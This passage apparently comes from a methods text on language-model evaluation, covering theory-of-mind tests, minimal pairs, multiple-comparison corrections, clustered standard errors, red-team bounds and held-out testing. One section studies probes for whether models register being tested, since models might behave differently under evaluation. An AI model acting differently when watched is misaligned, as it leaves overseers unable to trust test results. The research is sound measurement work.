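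These figures are for completions of "believes" or "thinks". Results on a second prompt for each story were more mixed. In the story where Sam finds the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly preferred "popcorn" as the completion of "She loves eating". Ullman had first reported an error there too, but traced it to a double space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

Eight alterations are few, and Ullman accepts that one could call them outliers. He replies by analogy that if a machine gets 100 products such as 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say it has learned 99% of multiplication. The likelihood ratio supports his argument. A machine with a memorised table is about as likely to get the 100 small products right as one with a general method, so those successes barely change the odds between the two explanations. The failure is much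 more likely if the machine has only a table.

This argument holds only if a model that tracks beliefs would rarely fail the altered items, which is doubtful for some of them. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step to find out why models get it wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that anyone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs would fail such an item half the time for this reason, while a model with the shortcut would fail it 95% of the time. A failure would then only roughly halve the odds that the model tracks beliefs. If the first model would fail just 5% of the time, the same failure would divide those odds by 19.

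A lack of knowledge about transparent plastic does not explain the answers about Mark, because he moved the cat himself. However, when the prompt was about where Mark will look for the cat, GPT-3.5's answers were split almost evenly, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in these models comes from two different questions, whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it computes them in a similar way. Most of the positive results concern the first question, and most of the negative ones use altered items to test the second, so both can be correct. Hu and colleagues consider the second question more important.

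Hu and colleagues also accept much of the criticism of altered items, which are more complicated than the originals and add demands that have little to do with beliefs. In an experiment by James Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered items than on the originals, though the models did significantly worse than the people. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using control items to test the extra demands separately, and comparing models with measured human performance instead of assuming that people get everything right.

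A model can also succeed without having the tested capability. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may also train a model on the items it failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". The model then passes those items even if its way of answering has not changed. This is hard to rule out for commercial models that developers keep updating, so Hu and colleagues suggest testing openly available models with fixed weights.

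Kosinski posed a dilemma: either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it in people either. Ullman rejects it, arguing that it is legitimate to consider what else is known about whoever is answering. Children learn from far less language than models do, and there is reason to think the two are built differently. This is an argument about prior odds. If passing a test multiplies the odds of belief-tracking against a shortcut by 5, prior odds of 10 to 1 for a child become 50 to 1, while prior odds of 1 to 10 for a model become 1 to 2. A test can therefore be good evidence about children and poor evidence about models, even when both give the same answers. Ullman's reply seems sound, although it depends on how confident anyone can be that models are so prone to shortcuts.

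The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a much stricter test. Each of the 40 tasks contained a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model received credit for a task only if it got all eight stories right. A rule that always attributes a false belief fails this test because it gives the wrong answer in the true-belief stories. Two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20% of the tasks, and older ones solved none, even though an older model had scored 70% under the original rules. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

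Ullman's figures describe GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, and he expected that later models might pass his alterations. GPT-4 did much better on Kosinski's controls. But according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 and other large models that pass a standard test of beliefs about beliefs sometimes fail reworded versions of it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on Steele and colleagues' visibility items. None of these results comes from the leading models of late 2026.

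### What 41 open models do

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families on 192 short stories. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The stories varied four things independently: whether the first character is present for the move, whether the final sentence says that he "thinks" the object is somewhere or that he "looks for" it, which place the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every story mentions both places twice, so counting mentions is no help. For each model and story, Trott and colleagues computed

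log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

The log odds of the old place over the new one should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when he was there. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds were reliably higher when he missed it, after a correction for the number of tests. But a model can be sensitive in this sense and still answer badly. A model whose log odds are −1 when the character missed the move and −3 when he was there chooses the new place every time and gets half the answers wrong. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, while people scored about 82.7%. Accuracy rose by roughly eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive but scored no higher than 73.4%.

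These results look worse than those of Steele and colleagues, who found that models with seven billion parameters could solve their visibility items. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 models, and the difference in results is probably largely due to the stories. Steele and colleagues state outright whom Carol sees, whereas in Trott and colleagues' stories the model must infer from a character's absence that he does not know about the move. A capability claim based on the first kind of story should therefore not extend to the second without a separate test.

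Trott and colleagues also tested whether the language statistics these models have learned can explain how people answer. They used each model's log odds to predict the human answers, then checked if the prediction improved when they included whether the character had seen the move. It did for all 41 models, so the models' word probabilities do not fully account for human performance. This finding is about people and does not show whether the models themselves succeed through word statistics, belief-tracking or some mixture.

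They also found that both people and models chose the original place more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are uncertain or false. In a test made up only of false-belief stories, this habit would be a shortcut that raised a model's score even if the model ignored what the character saw. In the balanced set, it helps with the false-belief stories but hurts with the others.

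### Choosing a sentence and writing one

Many of these scores compare the probabilities a model assigns to two answers that the evaluator supplies. That comparison can mislead even when the pairs are free of shortcuts, because a model in use writes its own text. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested how much the results of such comparisons differ from what models write. They used minimal pairs to look for faults that they had good reason to think translation systems do not have.

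Vamvas and Sennrich tested English–German translation systems for two faults. One was overuse of the vague German noun *Ding* ("thing"). They took correct German translations by human translators, replaced a random noun in each with *Ding*, and checked which version a system gave the higher probability. The other fault was a false genitive, as in *seit des Tags* for *seit dem Tag* ("since the day"). The systems very rarely produce either fault in their own translations, so if the test predicts their behaviour, they should give the correct version the higher probability almost every time.

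Vamvas and Sennrich trained a small system to imitate a larger one. The small system preferred the correct sentence in 94.7% of the *Ding* pairs and 91.2% of the genitive pairs. A reader of the second figure might conclude that the system uses the false genitive in nearly one case in eleven. The larger systems did better, at 99.1% and 95.4%.

The likely reason is that the system has to score sentences it would not have written. The words before the critical word come from a human translator, and the system's probabilities after them are a poor guide to how it continues its own translations. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the small system's results rose to 98.7% and 99.6%. They also tested for the omission of whole clauses, a fault that such systems do have, and the small system's score rose from 71.3% to 86.3%. The new pairs therefore removed most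 of the false alarms and still detected a real weakness.

The mismatch can also hide a weakness. Suppose a model is given the cup story and the words "Anna thinks the cup is", and assigns a probability of 3% to "blue", 1% to "red" and 20% to "still". It succeeds on the contrast because "blue" is more probable than "red". But it is more likely to write "still" than either colour, and the score doesn't show whether the rest of that sentence would match Anna's belief.

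Vamvas and Sennrich studied translation systems from 2021, and the size of the effect may well differ in current language models. They recommend building pairs from machine-written text when the aim is to predict what a system will write, and checking claims about its knowledge in a more natural setting. Pairs from human text are still useful for testing how a system handles unusual input. For the belief contrast, the evaluator can easily run a more natural check by letting the model answer the same questions in its own words and counting how often those answers match the ones she inferred from the probabilities.

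## What do statistical corrections add?

Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 belief items right. Each item offers two colours, so guessing would give about 100 correct answers. The evaluator also ran 19 other contrasts on the same model, and this one gave the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the baseline if the model were performing at the baseline. She wants to report that the model does better than guessing on belief items. Several errors could make that report wrong, and each has its own statistical correction.

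### Chance and base rates

The simplest error is to compare the score with the wrong baseline, or with none. For n independent items and a baseline p₀, the usual test statistic is

z = (score − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

which gives the distance from the baseline in standard errors. With a baseline of 50%, z is 0.20/0.035, or about 5.7. A guessing model would land that far from 100 right answers about twice in 100 million tests.

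The 50% baseline assumes the items are balanced. If "blue" is the right answer to 120 of the 200 items, a model that always answers "blue" scores 60% regardless of the story. Against that baseline, the same 140 right answers give a z of only 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004. It is better to balance the answers when writing the items, because any rule that always gives the same colour then scores 50%.

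### Twenty contrasts

If a model guesses on 20 independent contrasts, the probability that at least one of them has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator who picks the best of the 20 and judges it by the usual 0.05 threshold will therefore often report an ability the model lacks.

Sture Holm's procedure, from 1979, keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below a chosen level α. The evaluator sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

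α / (m − k + 1)

With α at 0.05 and 20 contrasts, the first threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the second is 0.05/19, and so on. She stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and counts that contrast and all later ones as not significant. The belief contrast's p-value is well below the first threshold if its items are independent.

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the contrasts the evaluator declares significant. She finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and declares the contrasts with the k smallest p-values significant. The first threshold is again 0.0025, but the second is 0.005 and the third 0.0075. The procedure suits a search for contrasts worth following up. Holm's procedure is better when even one false claim would be a serious problem, and it is valid however the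 contrasts depend on one another.

Either way, the evaluator must count every contrast she ran, including those she leaves out of the report. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies both corrections across all the comparisons.

A result that passes or fails a corrected threshold is easy to misread. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on three kinds of unrequested help and correlated the results with six standard benchmarks. These nine measures form 36 pairs, so they used Holm's procedure to correct for that many tests. The correlations between the benchmarks and the first two kinds of help stayed significant. The third kind was help offered after the user has said the task is finished, and none of its six correlations with the benchmarks stayed significant.

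This is weak discriminant evidence that the third kind is a separate ability, because with 16 models a fairly strong correlation can miss a strict significance threshold, and these correlations averaged 0.51. Harfi and colleagues have better evidence from comparing the averages directly. The benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.83 on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages ran from 0.08 to 0.57.

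### Items from the same template

Evaluators usually produce a set of 200 stories by writing a few templates and filling in different names, objects and colours. A model that misreads a template will tend to get most of the items built from it wrong, so ten items from one template carry less information than ten unrelated stories.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

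DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per template and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if the model's results on items from the same template are no more alike than its results on other items, and 1 if the model gets all the items from each template right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is the total number of items divided by the design effect.

If the 200 belief items come from 20 templates of ten, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample is 200/3.7, or about 54. The z statistic falls from 5.7 to 2.9 and the p-value rises to about 0.003, which is above Holm's first threshold. If this is still the smallest of the 20 p-values, no contrast passes under Holm's procedure. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, the belief contrast would still pass if the next-smallest p-value was 0.005 or less.

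This does not show that the model was guessing. The best estimate of its accuracy is still 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 82% when it accounts for the templates but not for the other contrasts. The evaluator has fairly good evidence about this one contrast, but not enough to single it out as the best of 20.

The result would pass if ρ were 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.3, but 0.3 is realistic for some tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for related questions. One benchmark, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The adjustment raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. The standard error tripled for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but rose by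 only a tenth for RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller's formula for the clustered standard error doesn't require a single value of ρ. It starts with the ordinary variance of the average score and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from one cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If items from one template tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

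The z statistic also assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful with 20 templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and reports that it also fails with clustered questions. A common remedy for a small number of clusters is Student's t distribution, here with 19 degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value from 0.003 to about 0.008. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to look only for scores above 50% could halve the p-value, but the resulting 0.004 would still fail Holm's threshold, whereas half of 0.003 would pass.

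The best remedy is to write more templates, as the effective sample sizes for a ρ of 0.3 show.

| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 30.7 | 65 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |

With 20 templates, the effective sample can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many names and colours the evaluator substitutes.

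Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Miller recommends treating their average as one score. Asking each question several times reduces the variance that comes from the model's inconsistency, but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, repetition can cut the total variance by at most two thirds.

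A report should also make clear what it counts. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found that four prompts led to at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were.

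### Comparing matched conditions

A designed contrast often requires comparing two conditions. Suppose the evaluator reverses the order of the sentences in all 200 stories and the model's score falls from 140 to 120. If she treats the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of items, the drop of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 4.7 points, which gives a z of 2.1.

But each reversed story has a twin, and a story that is hard in one order is probably hard in the other. A paired test uses the difference dᵢ between the two scores on each story, which is 1, 0 or −1:

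SE(paired) = √(Var(d)/n)

Suppose the model answers 30 stories correctly only in the original order and 10 correctly only in the reversed order. On the other 160, it gets both orders right or both wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then 3.1 points, and z is 3.2. Miller recommends the same formula for comparing two models on the same questions and gives a version for clustered items, which the evaluator would need here because her stories share templates.

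Matching can even make the usual standard error too large for a single score. On pairs like the opening one about Anna's cup, a model that gives the same colour as its answer to both questions always scores 50%, so its score has no sampling error. The formula for independent items would still give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for 200 items. Miller's clustered formula correctly gives zero, because the two scores in each pair deviate from the mean in opposite directions, and the negative products of these deviations cancel the squared deviations.

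### A real effect can have the wrong cause

If the last colour in the story is the right answer in 70% of the 200 independent items from the first calculation, a model that always repeats the last colour will get 140 right. That score gives the same z of 5.7. It is significantly better than guessing because the model follows a rule that is right more often than chance.

None of the corrections can detect the shortcut. The p-value measures how poorly guessing explains the score, and the corrections make that measurement accurate. With 2,000 independent items and 1,400 right answers, z rises to 17.9, but the shortcut still explains the result perfectly. By the likelihood argument given earlier, the score favours the variable over the shortcut only if a model that used Anna's belief would be more likely to score 70% than one that used the shortcut.

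An evaluator who suspects this shortcut can use 70% as her baseline, which makes z zero. She can also reverse the stories, since a model that only repeated the last colour would then fall to 60 right answers out of 200. The drop to 120 in the paired example is far too small for such a model. The useful evidence here comes from the reversed stories, and the statistics help her judge whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

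Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' hand-written rules score high on the grammar test BLiMP, even though they ignore sentence structure. BLiMP is so large that no reasonable correction would make those scores statistically insignificant.

### Fixed items and sampled items

Whether the evaluator needs a standard error depends on what she wants to claim. If she compares the probabilities of "blue" and "red", as in a minimal pair, the model will normally make the same choice on a given item every time, so there is no uncertainty about its score of 70% on these 200 items. She needs a standard error if she wants to say how the model would do on other stories of the same kind.

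In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested people on a sample of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for differences between people but not for the possibility that a different sample of words might have given a different result. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An evaluator commits the same fallacy if she tests 20 story templates, computes an error estimate that ignores the choice of templates, and reports a finding about stories in general.

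The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now recommends making this choice explicit. Its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of items) from generalized accuracy (performance on all potential items similar to those). The report analyses 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST explains in its summary that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

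Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. For the belief items, a simple one would be

log [P(right) / P(wrong)] = a + tⱼ + uᵢ

where a reflects the model's overall ability, tⱼ is an adjustment for template j, and uᵢ is an adjustment for item i. The evaluator treats the adjustments as random draws and estimates how much they vary. This usually gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, at the price of more assumptions. One such assumption is that items are equally correlated in every cluster. Where some clusters are much more uniform than others, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses a pooled approximation.

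Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered more consistently when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from question to question. Repeating each question would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

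NIST's practical guidance is less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a first draft of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. In November it requested comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement institutes, has also published guidance on automated evaluations, but it does not cover how to interpret the results.

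### Generalizability theory

Templates are one of many choices an evaluator makes, along with the wording of the question, the prompt format and the scoring method. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on such choices, which they called facets. The theory divides the variance in scores into parts due to the object of measurement (here, the model), each facet, and the interactions between them.

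The interactions matter most for comparing models. A wording that raises every model's score by five points leaves their order unchanged, but a wording that raises one model's score and lowers another's can reverse it. Asking more questions with that wording will then only measure the reversed order more precisely.

For a test with k wordings and n items, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects stable differences between models is

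Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

The numerator σ²ₘ is the variance between models. The next two terms are the model-by-wording and model-by-item interactions, and σ²ᵣ is the residual variance. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but does not change σ²ₘw/k. By convention, researchers look for an Eρ² of at least 0.80.

### Thirty-six ways to frame a prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied this theory to probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers want such probes because test results would be misleading if a model behaved differently under test. The usual method is itself a designed contrast. A researcher records activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. The model's score is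 how much better than chance this direction separates other items labelled as testing or deployment.

The method does not specify how to announce an evaluation or describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each, combined them into 36 framings, and put the same task text in each framing. He computed scores for four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using 400 labelled items. The table gives the scores for three framings that announce the same monitored trial but describe ordinary use differently. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

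| Description of ordinary use | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first description would report that larger models register testing more strongly, but the third description would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies disagreed about the direction of this trend, and both results fall within Noël's range.

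Correlations over four models can easily be accidents. Noël therefore split the 400 items in half many times and computed each framing's trend separately on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, so they are not mainly due to the choice of items. But every split used the same four models, and another four might have shown different trends.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With the usual single framing and single sample of items, Eρ² was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to just 0.021, because the interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, still short of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if models differed as much as the published scores suggest.

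When Noël also varied details that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include and how to treat line breaks, those details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from four models in one family, which leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ. Noël also composed the framings deliberately, and framings sampled from what researchers actually write might vary less. When he repeated the experiment on two more families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, he again found correlations of both signs and a small share of variance due to the model, but Eρ² ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The general finding seems sound for this method and these models. Noël claims only that the score depends mainly on the prompt, not that models fail to represent being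 tested.

A direction could score consistently well across framings by picking up an item's format, without carrying any information about testing. The items labelled as testing were multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as deployment were real requests from users. A simple classifier based on which words appear in an item, with no access to any language model, separated the two almost perfectly.

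In the belief contrast, the wording of the question corresponds to Noël's framing. An evaluator who wants to compare two models should ask about Anna in many ways ("What colour does Anna think the cup is?", "What would Anna say if someone asked her the colour?") and report the results for each wording, even if this leaves fewer stories per wording.

### From a test to deployment

A test is usually meant to help predict how a model will behave in use. Kaur lists three conditions for this inference. Statistical sufficiency requires enough independent test items to distinguish a real difference from noise. Distributional validity requires test inputs that represent those the model will meet in use. Structural generalization requires success beyond the particular items, so that passing reflects the underlying property rather than a tendency to pass the test.

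The corrections described so far help meet the first condition. Varying templates and wordings helps with the other two, but only as far as the variations resemble the inputs the model will encounter.

All three conditions matter when the evaluator is looking for a harmful ability and finds no successes. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

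p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero successes in 200 trials support an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. With 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and with 2,100 it is 0.14%. A rate of 0.57% would still produce nearly six successes in 1,000 attempts.

Rare successes are easy to miss. Kaur calculates that a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of having no successes in 520 trials. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 trials, compared with 299 when the true rate is 1%.

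Related items weaken the bound just as they weakened the belief result. If 200 trials come from 20 templates, and the ten trials from each always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only 20 independent trials and the bound rises from 1.5% to 14%. She can't estimate the correlation from a run of zeros, because every trial had the same outcome. She has to estimate it from tests in which some trials succeeded, or assume a cautious value.

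The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. A model could have a low success rate on the test and a high one in use if the inputs that lead to success are rare in the test but common in use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the prompts represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to test this.

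## What does success on held-out items add?

After a model succeeds on a set of belief stories, an evaluator can test it again on held-out items, which nobody has used to train the model or tune the prompt. The explanations that a second success rules out depend on how the held-out items differ from the first stories.

### Four ways for an item to be new

Suppose that in the stories Olga sees a vase and Ravi then paints it, sometimes after she has left the room and sometimes while she watches. A model with the tested capability reports the last colour Olga learned of, but a model could instead use a shortcut and report the colour the vase had when she was last in the room. This shortcut distinguishes Olga's belief from the vase's actual colour, gives the right answer in the true-belief stories and works whichever sentence comes first.

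| What is new | Example | Last colour Olga learned of | Colour when Olga was last in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from the same generator | Olga leaves while the vase is green, and Ravi paints it white | green | green |
| Template | "Ravi painted the vase white. Olga had seen it green, but she had gone home by then." | green | green |
| Format | The same events as a log of times and actions, with an answer in the model's own words | green | green |
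| Domain where the rules disagree | Ravi paints the vase white after Olga leaves, then phones to tell her | white | green |

A generator is whatever produced the original items, such as a program that fills names and colours into templates. Success on new items from it is good evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the original pairs and guessed at random on all other items would get a new pair right 25% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that uses Olga's belief. Ten correct new pairs, if they are independent, multiply the odds in favour of the second model by (0.95/0.25)¹⁰, or more than 600,000. New items also remove the effect of the evaluator's luck in choosing a contrast. If she picked the best of 20 contrasts and then tests only that one on new items, the new score needs no correction for the other 19.

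New templates help rule out rules tied to the old sentences, such as answering with the colour that belongs to the first name after "sees". New formats help rule out rules tied to the test's layout, such as preferring the first answer on a list. A new format can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to belief, since the model may misread the log. The evaluator can check for this by asking, in the same format, what colour the vase is now.

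Both rules in the table give the same answers to all of these items, so success on them doesn't change the odds between the rules. With slips of 5%, as before, one correct answer to the phone story multiplies the odds in favour of the belief rule by 19. But it may not rule out other shortcuts. For example, a model that reports the last colour Olga saw or heard anyone mention will also pass the phone story, but it will fail a version in which Olga knows that Ravi is joking.

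### Items that the model has already seen

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data contamination. An evaluator can keep items out of her own tuning, but she usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

The model that got 140 of 200 belief items right scored significantly above chance, as guessing would give about 100. But if its training data contained 80 of the 200 items and it recalled all 80 answers, it got only 60 of the other 120 right, which is no better than guessing.

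A prominent recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects in which a model has to change the code so that it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that the audit found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also checked the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate.

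The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts the original programmer's solution but rejects other correct ones, it favours memorisation over skill, because a model that has memorised the original passes while a model that works out its own solution may fail.

Testers can alter published items so that stored answers no longer work. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which some models did worse on a popular school-mathematics benchmark when the testers changed only the numbers. But a model can still succeed on the altered items by using a rule that works for every problem of the same form, and it can learn such a rule from similar problems without having seen any of the test items.

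### A hundred networks with nearly equal scores

Most test sets in language processing contain new items from the same source as the training items. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) call success on such items "in-distribution generalisation" and success on items from a different source "out-of-distribution generalisation". They show that in-distribution generalisation can be a poor predictor of out-of-distribution generalisation.

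Researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. On 9,815 new items from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of items.

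McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, the test described earlier for reliance on shared words. One question is whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions of this form, the copies scored from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On questions where relying on shared words gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

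The 100 copies had looked interchangeable on the ordinary test. Relying on shared words evidently lowers scores very little there, so the test could not measure how much each copy relied on them. None of the copies had mastered the grammar, since even the best got a third of the swapped sentences wrong. BERT is long out of date, but the finding is about what an ordinary test set can detect, which does not depend on the model's age. The finding also means that a good result on a new domain may not hold for a second training run of the same model. McCoy and colleagues recommend testing several runs.

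The copies also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the better and worse copies lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that gradually changing the weights of one kind of copy into those of the other would produce intermediate networks that do worse than either.

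### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

McCoy and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether a network that predicts very well has learned the structure that generated its data. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

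The simulation followed Newton's law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between sun and planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output the size of this force. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its answers on five samples of new orbits. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of them contained a single mass and no distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

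The five formulas probably don't correspond to five laws inside the network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, it will partly fit their errors, which vary between samples. The comparison is also uneven, because the simpler method received the masses while the network had to infer them, and a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the further training, since only the distance varies within a system. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a wrong formula. There is fairly strong evidence that this network did not organise orbits by Newton's variables, but much weaker evidence about what it did instead.

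Their results for the board game Othello show more clearly what a network may learn instead of the full structure. A transformer trained on lists of moves picked a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained it on new tasks, it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. A network does not need to distinguish such boards to predict legal moves. It had still learned a good deal about the game, since after further training it could predict which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had not been trained on the move lists.

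*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network exact coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to handle its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

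| Past positions available | Variance in the force that a linear probe recovers | Variance in the shape of the ellipse that a linear probe recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

Planets move in ellipses, so a network with 100 past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. With only two positions, it has no long curve to fit, and the force becomes more useful. The table supports this account but doesn't prove it, because the network may not use everything that a probe can read from it.

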